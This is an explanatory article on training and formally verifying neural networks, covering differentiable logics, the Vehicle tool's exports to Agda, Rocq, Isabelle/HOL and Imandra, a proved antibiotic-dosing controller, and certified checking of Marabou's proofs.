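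Varnai and Dimarogonas proved in 2020 that no rule for "and" on two real numbers can have three desirable properties at once: idempotence (combining a with a gives a), associativity (the grouping does not matter) and shadow-lifting (increasing either input increases the result). Suppose a rule had all three, and let c be the combination of 1 and 2. Then c lies strictly between 1 and 2, by idempotence and shadow-lifting. By associativity, combining 1 with c is the same as combining 1 with 1 and then with 2, which gives c. But 1 is less than c, so by shadow-lifting the result must also be less than the combination of c with c, which is c. This is a contradiction.

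The maximum lacks shadow-lifting. DL2 and product logic are not idempotent. STL, a rule that Varnai and Dimarogonas designed for Signal Temporal Logic, is not associative. QLL is not idempotent either, but it is off only by a constant, since combining a with a gives a + (log 2)/p. With p = 1, two requirements that each hold with a margin of 0.5 produce a loss of 0.19, which wrongly indicates a violation. This error is on the safe side for "and", but for "or" it means that two requirements that both fail by 0.5 produce −0.19, which wrongly indicates success.

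### Errors that Rocq exposed

A mistake in the translation would send training towards the wrong target. *Taming Differentiable Logics with Coq Formalisation* (Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues, 2024) therefore defines DL2, STL and four fuzzy logics in one framework and checks their properties with the theorem prover. It calls a logic sound if every formula the logic rates as completely true is true and every formula it rates as completely false is false. Łukasiewicz logic and the related Yager logic are not sound. In the team's version of Łukasiewicz logic, the false statement "3 ≤ 1" has a truth value of 0.5. Because "or" adds truth values, "3 ≤ 1 or 3 ≤ 1" has a value of 1, which means completely true. The team proved DL2 and STL sound only for formulas without negation.

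The work also exposed gaps in earlier proofs. Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues (2026), in *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory*, report that some of them had assumed in an earlier paper that their fuzzy comparisons stayed between 0 and 1. This had seemed too obvious to prove, but the formalisation revealed errors. The published argument that STL is shadow-lifting had omitted some cases and a step that needs L'Hôpital's rule, a theorem about limits of fractions. The team proved a general version of the rule and added it to Rocq's mathematical library. Neither formalisation includes QLL, although Capucci and colleagues credit Janis Bailitis with a separate one.

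### The 2026 experiments

In *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification* (2026), Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues compared these logics on images of handwritten digits (MNIST) and clothing, and photographs of dice. The images were all 28 × 28 pixels, and the networks had two small convolutional layers. They trained each version with five random seeds, without tuning the settings for each logic. They then ran Marabou through Vehicle on a random subset of the test images, with a limit of 30 seconds per case. Even so, verification took almost nine days of computing, compared with less than four for training.

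The difference was clearest for classification robustness on MNIST with ε = 0.2. The figures are average percentages, with p = 5 for QLL and the corresponding setting for STL.

| Training | Accuracy | Withstood attack using own logic | Withstood attack using QLL | Verified | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 97.6 | – | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Four fuzzy logics | 97.5–97.6 | 92.3–94.7 | 0.2–0.3 | 0.0 | 0.2–0.5 |
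| STL | 97.7 | 68.5 | 8.2 | 0.0 | 4.0 |
| DL2 | 97.1 | 70.4 | 23.1 | 10.4 | 26.4 |
| QLL | 96.1 | 67.7 | 67.8 | 46.0 | 30.0 |

The networks trained with fuzzy logics looked the safest only because the attack that used their training logic had poor gradients. That attack failed in more than 90% of cases, but Marabou could not verify any of those cases, and an attack based on QLL found violations in more than 99% of them. A violation is a genuine counterexample whichever logic the attack used to find it. For networks trained with QLL, the two attacks gave almost the same result.

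The results vary widely between seeds. The standard deviation is 23.2 percentage points for QLL and 21.6 for DL2, twice DL2's average. Since Marabou left 30% of the QLL cases undecided, the property could hold in as many as 76%. When the team halved the radius of the ball, the verified share rose to 88.2% for QLL and 38.6% for DL2. On clothing images with the full radius, the verified share for QLL was 23.2%.

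Another test required that a network never confuse clothing with footwear, even if it mistakes a coat for a shirt. The paper's introduction gives the share of cases verified with QLL as 97.4%, but its main table gives 87.2%. According to the appendix, the higher figure is for p = 1 and the lower one for p = 5, with 90.4% for p = 2 and 88.0% for p = 10. Most of the difference comes from cases that Marabou couldn't decide within the time limit, which made up 2.0% with p = 1 and 12.0% with p = 5. It found counterexamples in less than 1% of cases with either setting. The introduction uses QLL's best setting, but this hardly affects the comparison with DL2, which reached 31.0%, and STL, which reached at most 28.4%. Accuracy fell from 87.4% with ordinary training to 84.4% with p = 1 and 85.2% with p = 5.

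Flinkow and colleagues write that QLL "consistently performs better than any other differentiable logic", but their results do not quite support this. On strong classification robustness for MNIST, QLL and STL both reached 93.4%, and DL2 reached 24.2%. The tie is unsurprising, because the property is a single comparison with no "and", which both logics translate in the same way. The result suggests that much of their advantage over DL2 comes from allowing negative losses. Despite its name, the property is weaker here than ordinary classification robustness, because it requires the correct digit's raw score to stay above 0.7 but allows another digit to score higher.

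The dice results were poorer. The data set has only 340 photographs, and one specification requires the network to report exactly one face from each opposite pair. This was verified in 14.7% of cases after training with QLL, 10.6% with STL and 6.2% with ordinary training, with standard deviations between 6 and 10 points. DL2 and the fuzzy logics did worse than ordinary training. A simpler specification requires only that the network never report two opposite faces together. STL did slightly better than QLL on it when both parameters were 5, with 73.5% against 69.7%, and the two were almost equal at their best settings.

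Flinkow and colleagues describe the experiments as "purely demonstrative". They also have no theorem that establishes how low the loss must be for verification to succeed, so running the solver is still the only way to find out whether a network can be verified.

### A drone and a toy car

Controllers often need specifications that cover a range of sensor readings, like the one for the car in a crosswind, and not just a ball around each example. In *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning*, Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues (2025) extended PGD to search any box with fixed limits for each input, and combined this with a choice of differentiable logics. They tested it on a simulated gliding drone whose network moves the centre of mass to follow a straight path. One specification requires the network to make the drone pitch down when it is far above the path. The share of test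 cases that withstood an attack on this property rose from 34% with ordinary training to 98% with DL2. For another property, which requires a moderate output near the path, the share rose from 0% to 95%.

The trade-off was that the drone became less precise. Its typical error grew from 3% of the controller's output range to between 5.5% and 18%, depending on the property and the logic. All these results were measured using attacks, and the MNIST experiments show that such measurements can be far too optimistic. The boxes also cannot express a condition such as "above the path", where the limit on the drone's height depends on its horizontal position.

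Bukhari, Flinkow and colleagues at Maynooth University, including two of Komendantskaya's later co-authors, tried the approach on a small robot car in *Creating a Formally Verified Neural Network for Autonomous Navigation* (2024). They built the car to follow a Lego road by finding the centre of the track in camera images. They took 385 photographs and trained a network with about 234,000 parameters for standard robustness, using Gödel logic. After this training, the network satisfied the property much more often in tests, but the team could not verify it. Two solvers did not support its layers, another crashed, and a fourth returned "unknown".

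Another tool, NNV, did calculate limits on the output for one 112-pixel-wide sample image. When each pixel could change by 0.001, the track's centre could lie anywhere between pixels 9 and 107 for the ordinary network, and between 8 and 107 for the one trained on the specification. With changes of 0.01, NNV could not rule out any position in the image. The limits may be this wide because of the tool's approximations as well as the network. Bukhari and colleagues blame part of the difficulty on max-pooling and tanh layers, which many solvers handle badly, so engineers who want a proof have to design the network for the solver from the start.

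### Certified training

Certified training offers stronger guarantees because it calculates limits on the output for the entire ball, while PGD looks for one bad input. For example, in the neuron that computes "and", inputs between 0.9 and 1 can only give sums between 0 and 0.1. In a larger network, the method passes such intervals from layer to layer and trains on the worst output they allow. If that output satisfies the property, the calculation proves that the property holds for the whole ball.

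The intervals tend to widen with each layer and include outputs that the network can never produce. Training must therefore make the network easy to analyse as well as robust, which usually lowers its accuracy. Most certified training also aims at robustness in ε-balls, whereas a differentiable logic accepts any combination of "and", "or" and comparisons. In 2025 Flinkow and colleagues suggested bringing ideas from certified training into their framework. The 2026 experiments do not compare QLL with certified training or ordinary adversarial training, so they do not show whether it would produce more robust networks than either.

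## How do results reach Agda, Imandra and other theorem provers, and what must be trusted?

The file that Vehicle exports to a theorem prover contains the specification but none of the network's weights. In the car example, the file declares a function called `controller`, which takes two numbers and returns one, and includes the assumption that this function meets the steering requirement. It contains no other information about `controller`.

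### Why the network stays outside

Daggitt and colleagues argued in 2026 that loading the network itself into a theorem prover would be impractical. PyTorch, a standard library for training networks, has about 3,500 operators. Earlier projects that put trained networks into Rocq, Isabelle/HOL and Imandra supported only three and had trouble with larger networks. One of these was the lab's own 2022 project, in which Remi Desmartin and colleagues wrote networks as programs that Imandra could run and reason about. Daggitt and colleagues added that they knew of no theorem prover that connects to the main training libraries or to the custom chips that run many controllers, and that tools built inside one prover would not help users of another.

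*TorchLean* (2026) instead has users define and train a network inside the theorem prover Lean, and the same definition is used to run and verify it. This guards against a valid proof about the wrong computation, which can happen when an exported file pads images differently from the original network. It also weakens the argument that training has to happen outside the theorem prover, although TorchLean still relies on some unverified fast numerical routines.

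Because the network is kept outside Agda, someone could retrain it and forget to verify the new version. Vehicle therefore stores Marabou's result in a cache, along with the network file's location and a hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents. When Agda rechecks the proof, it calls Vehicle, which calculates the hash again. If even one weight has changed, the hashes differ and the check fails. Otherwise, Agda accepts the proof without Marabou running again. A matching hash does not prove that Marabou was right, or that the car is running the same file.

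### Tests and propositions

Agda and Rocq distinguish Booleans from propositions. A Boolean is a value of true or false that a program can use to choose what to do next. The condition "x ≤ 0" gives a Boolean, because a computer that has x can work out the answer. "For every x, the network's output is positive" is a proposition, which someone must prove or assume, because nobody can try infinitely many inputs and the prover does not contain the network.

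Vehicle calls both Booleans and propositions `Bool`, because the distinction may be unfamiliar to machine learning engineers, so the compiler has to work out which one each expression needs. Suppose a specification defines `neg b = not b` and uses `neg` both in an `if` condition and in front of a "for all". The `if` needs a Boolean to choose a branch, while the "for all" can only be a proposition. The compiler reruns its type-checker with types that allow either reading, then produces two versions of `neg`. A "for all" inside an `if` condition causes an error, because it is a proposition where a Boolean is needed.

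### Four theorem provers

Vehicle at first exported only to Agda, which the team chose because they knew it well. Agda turned out to be a poor choice for physical systems because its standard library has no tensors, differential equations or standard definition of the real numbers. Vehicle therefore has to replace real numbers with fractions, which is sound only if the network avoids functions such as tanh, whose values are usually not fractions. Daggitt and colleagues added exports to three other provers instead of building the missing mathematics in Agda.

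| | Agda | Rocq | Isabelle/HOL | Imandra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependent types | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Real numbers | Fractions only | Yes, with calculus | Yes, with calculus | Yes, without calculus |
| Tensor library | New, 192 lines | New, 939 lines | Existing, 783 lines | New, 1,055 lines |
| Other code in the prover | 204 lines | 219 lines | 178 lines | 684 lines |
| Export code in Vehicle | 772 lines | 720 lines | 981 lines | 862 lines |
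| Proof cache | Yes | Yes | No | No |

Agda and Rocq have dependent types, which can include a value such as the length of a list, so they can directly express the type "tensor of two real numbers". In Isabelle/HOL the type does not include the size, and adding tensors of different sizes gives an undefined result. Vehicle avoids this by defining a new type for each size. Imandra's tensors include a list of their dimensions, which functions can check.

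Each export to a prover needed fewer than 1,000 lines of code in Vehicle, compared with about 64,000 for training and verification. This supports the decision to build training and verification once, outside any prover. The team proved the theorem about the car in all four provers.

The provers also differ in how they encode the assumption about the network. In Rocq and Imandra it is an axiom, which the prover accepts without proof. Isabelle/HOL puts it in a "locale", a named context whose theorems apply to any function that meets the stated assumptions. If someone later proved that a particular network met them, Isabelle could apply those theorems to it without an axiom.

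### A proof about antibiotic doses

Daggitt and colleagues' larger example is a device that gives the antibiotic vancomycin. The drug's concentration in the blood changes continuously, whereas the car moves in separate steps, so they used Rocq, whose libraries cover derivatives and exponentials. The network receives the patient's current drug concentration, temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight, and returns a dose.

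The one-compartment model treats the body as a single volume of blood, V. The drug enters the blood at a rate kₐ and leaves it at a rate kₑ. At a time t after a dose D, that dose contributes the concentration

C(D, t) = D · kₐ / (V(kₐ − kₑ)) · (e^(−kₑt) − e^(−kₐt))

This rises from zero to a peak at time ln(kₐ/kₑ)/(kₐ − kₑ) and then falls. The total concentration is the sum of the contributions from all doses so far.

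The network property requires the current concentration plus the peak concentration from the new dose to stay within the safe limit. The exported file uses kₐ = 4.5, kₑ = 3.5, V = 10 and a limit of 30. With these values, the concentration from a dose peaks after about 0.25 units of time, at about 0.0415 times the size of the dose. If the current concentration is 20, the network may therefore give a dose of up to about 240, which adds at most 10.

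Marabou cannot calculate the exponentials in this formula, so the specification replaces each with a lower and an upper bound, such as 0.4149 and 0.415. The team proved in Rocq that each true value lies between its bounds.

The safety proof is an induction over the doses. The induction step assumes that the concentration has stayed within the limit until the next dose. All earlier doses are past their peaks by then, so their contributions can only fall, and the new dose adds at most its own peak. The total therefore never exceeds the concentration at the time of the new dose plus the new peak, and the network property keeps that sum within the limit. This proves infinite-horizon safety, meaning that the concentration stays within the limit at every moment and for any number of doses.

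The Rocq proof takes about 1,200 lines. Part of the work was general mathematics. For example, the formula for the total includes the maximum of two functions, so the team had to prove when such a maximum has a derivative. They have since added this result to Rocq's analysis library.

To show that a network can meet the specification, they built one with 5 inputs, hidden layers of 128 and 64 neurons, and 1 output, for a total of about 9,000 constants. Unlike the controller in *Vancomycert*, they trained this network on the specification through Vehicle. They then verified it with Marabou.

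Reachability tools such as CORA and JuliaReach instead calculate a set that contains every state such a system could be in after one step, then after two, and so on. The calculation is automatic, and nobody has to find a suitable network property first. But it becomes harder as the system grows or the period lengthens, and Daggitt and colleagues report that the guarantees rarely extend beyond a few hundred steps. They believe theirs is the first infinite-horizon proof in a general-purpose theorem prover for a continuous system with a neural controller.

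The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- **The model is accurate.** Real patients are more complicated than one compartment, and the study used simulated data.
- **Doses are far enough apart.** Each must reach its peak before the next. Otherwise an earlier dose could still be rising when the network gives a new one.
- **The patient is within the specified range.** Marabou checked the network for ages 18 to 89, weights of 50 to 100 kg and temperatures of 36.5 to 40°C.
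- **The rates are right.** The Rocq proof works for any positive, unequal kₐ and kₑ, but Marabou checks the network for particular values. A patient with different rates would need another run of the solver, and perhaps another network.

The published specification also sets an upper limit on doses, but its lower limit is zero, so a network that always gave a dose of zero would pass. The exported version requires a positive dose, but a constant dose of 0.0005 would satisfy it. The proof therefore rules out an overdose but doesn't show that the patient receives enough of the drug to treat an infection.

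The two versions differ because the team had to adapt the specification for Marabou, which handles strict inequalities poorly. When the concentration is within 1% of the limit, the exported file requires only that the dose be below 0.001. At a concentration of exactly 30, the original requirement would allow no dose at all. The excess is at most about 0.00004, which hardly matters medically, but the exported properties do not quite imply the original one.

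### Checking Marabou's proofs

When Marabou finds a counterexample, anyone can check it by running the network on that input. A result that no counterexample exists is much harder to check. Marabou is too large and complex to verify directly, so its developers made it produce a proof certificate that a simpler program can check. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that Marabou's own checker is a C++ program that uses floating-point arithmetic, which rounds each result to a fixed number of digits. Rounding errors could therefore affect the check as well as the original result.

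In *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*, Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2025) replaced this checker with one they could prove correct. Companies such as Goldman Sachs use Imandra to verify financial software. Its language is based on the programming language OCaml, so the team could run the checker and prove theorems about it in the same system. Imandra also uses exact arithmetic.

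The certificate follows the structure of Marabou's search. Marabou works best with ReLU neurons, whose activation function returns its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. Each neuron therefore has two linear cases. When Marabou cannot settle a query directly, it considers a neuron's two cases separately, which produces a tree. At the end of each branch, the certificate gives a vector of weights that combine the network's equations into a contradiction. The Farkas lemma guarantees that such a vector exists whenever the linear constraints have no solution.

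Desmartin and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has two inputs between 0 and 1 and two ReLU neurons, with outputs f₁ and f₂. The query asks whether the network's output y can lie between 4 and 5. One of the network's five equations is

2f₂ − f₁ − y = 0

Marabou splits on the neuron that produces f₂. If that neuron is inactive, f₂ is 0. Since f₁ is at least 0 and y is at least 4, the left-hand side of the third equation is at most −4 and cannot equal 0. The vector for this branch is (0, 0, 1, 0, 0), which means using the third equation once and ignoring the others. If the neuron is active, f₂ is at most 1, so the left-hand side is at most 2 − 0 − 4 = −2, and the same vector works. In a realistic network, the vector combines many equations. Finding the right weights can take a long search, but checking them needs only multiplication and addition.

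The checker also confirms that every split corresponds to a ReLU neuron in the query. Desmartin and colleagues proved in Imandra that if the checker accepts a certificate, the query has no solution. To do this, they had to prove that the two cases of each split cover every possibility.

They compared the two checkers on networks for predicting vehicle collisions and for steering a robot. The times are averages per query.

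| Task | ReLU neurons | Certificates | Marabou's search | C++ checker | Imandra checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision prediction | 137 | 276 | 5.40 s | 0.003 s | 24.64 s |
| Robot navigation | 32 | 180 | 5.62 s | 0.03 s | 26.72 s |

Both checkers accepted every certificate. Desmartin and colleagues emphasise that the Imandra checker took less than five times as long as Marabou's search, which may be acceptable for a check that engineers run once before deployment. But it was about 8,000 times slower than the C++ checker on collision prediction and 900 times slower on robot navigation. They attribute this to exact arithmetic and to storing data in lists, which are easy to reason about but slow.

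The test also excluded certificates of 5 MB or more. This limit matters because *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) reports that certificates tend to be extremely large. The team also switched off some of Marabou's shortcuts for narrowing the possible values of a neuron, although Marabou needs them for larger networks. The Imandra checker can process these shortcuts, but nobody has yet proved that part of it sound.

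*PICID* (2025) offers another way to check Marabou's proofs independently, by translating them into Alethe, an existing proof format for SMT solvers. None of this is yet part of Vehicle. In *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025), Komendantskaya calls for languages such as Vehicle to include certificate checking and for more solvers to produce certificates.

### What must still be trusted

Every computer-checked proof depends on the prover's core. A proof that uses Vehicle also depends on the compiler, because a mistranslated property could result in a correct proof of the wrong requirement. The lab's Agda proofs do not cover the export, for which Daggitt and colleagues give only a short argument that the step separating Booleans from propositions preserves meaning. This argument is not computer-checked, and it assumes that the type-checker is correct. They consider the risk of a mismatch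 low because Vehicle's language is far smaller than a prover's logic and the compiler simplifies each specification before exporting it.

They also acknowledge that users cannot reason in the prover about the inside of the network, but they know of no practical case that requires this. They suggest that if the parts of a network had a clear meaning, engineers could probably specify each part separately.

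The solver is a more serious concern, because the prover accepts its result without evidence. Desmartin and colleagues cite 2021 work by Jia and Rinard, and by Zombori and colleagues, showing how attackers can exploit numerical errors in verifiers. Daggitt and colleagues expect certificates to fit into Vehicle "seamlessly". Even with certificates, the Imandra theorem starts from Marabou's internal equations, so someone would still have to show that these match the network file and the Vehicle specification.

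Certificates would not solve the problem of rounding. The proofs are about real numbers, while the deployed network uses floating-point arithmetic, where the order of operations can change the result. In the common 64-bit format, (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ gives 0 because the computer rounds away the 1, but (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 gives 1. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that detect such differences and change their behaviour in response. These networks can pass verification and then behave differently on the machine where they run, and all the verifiers tested were vulnerable.

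These networks were deliberately built to cause such failures, so the result does not show that ordinary training produces them. The result matters most when engineers verify a network from someone they do not trust. For ordinary networks, engineers could leave a margin, for example by requiring the car's controller to stay within 1.2 instead of 1.25. They would still have to prove that rounding on the car's own hardware never changes the output by more than 0.05. Szász and colleagues argue that guarantees about deployed networks take significantly more computation than guarantees that assume real-number arithmetic.
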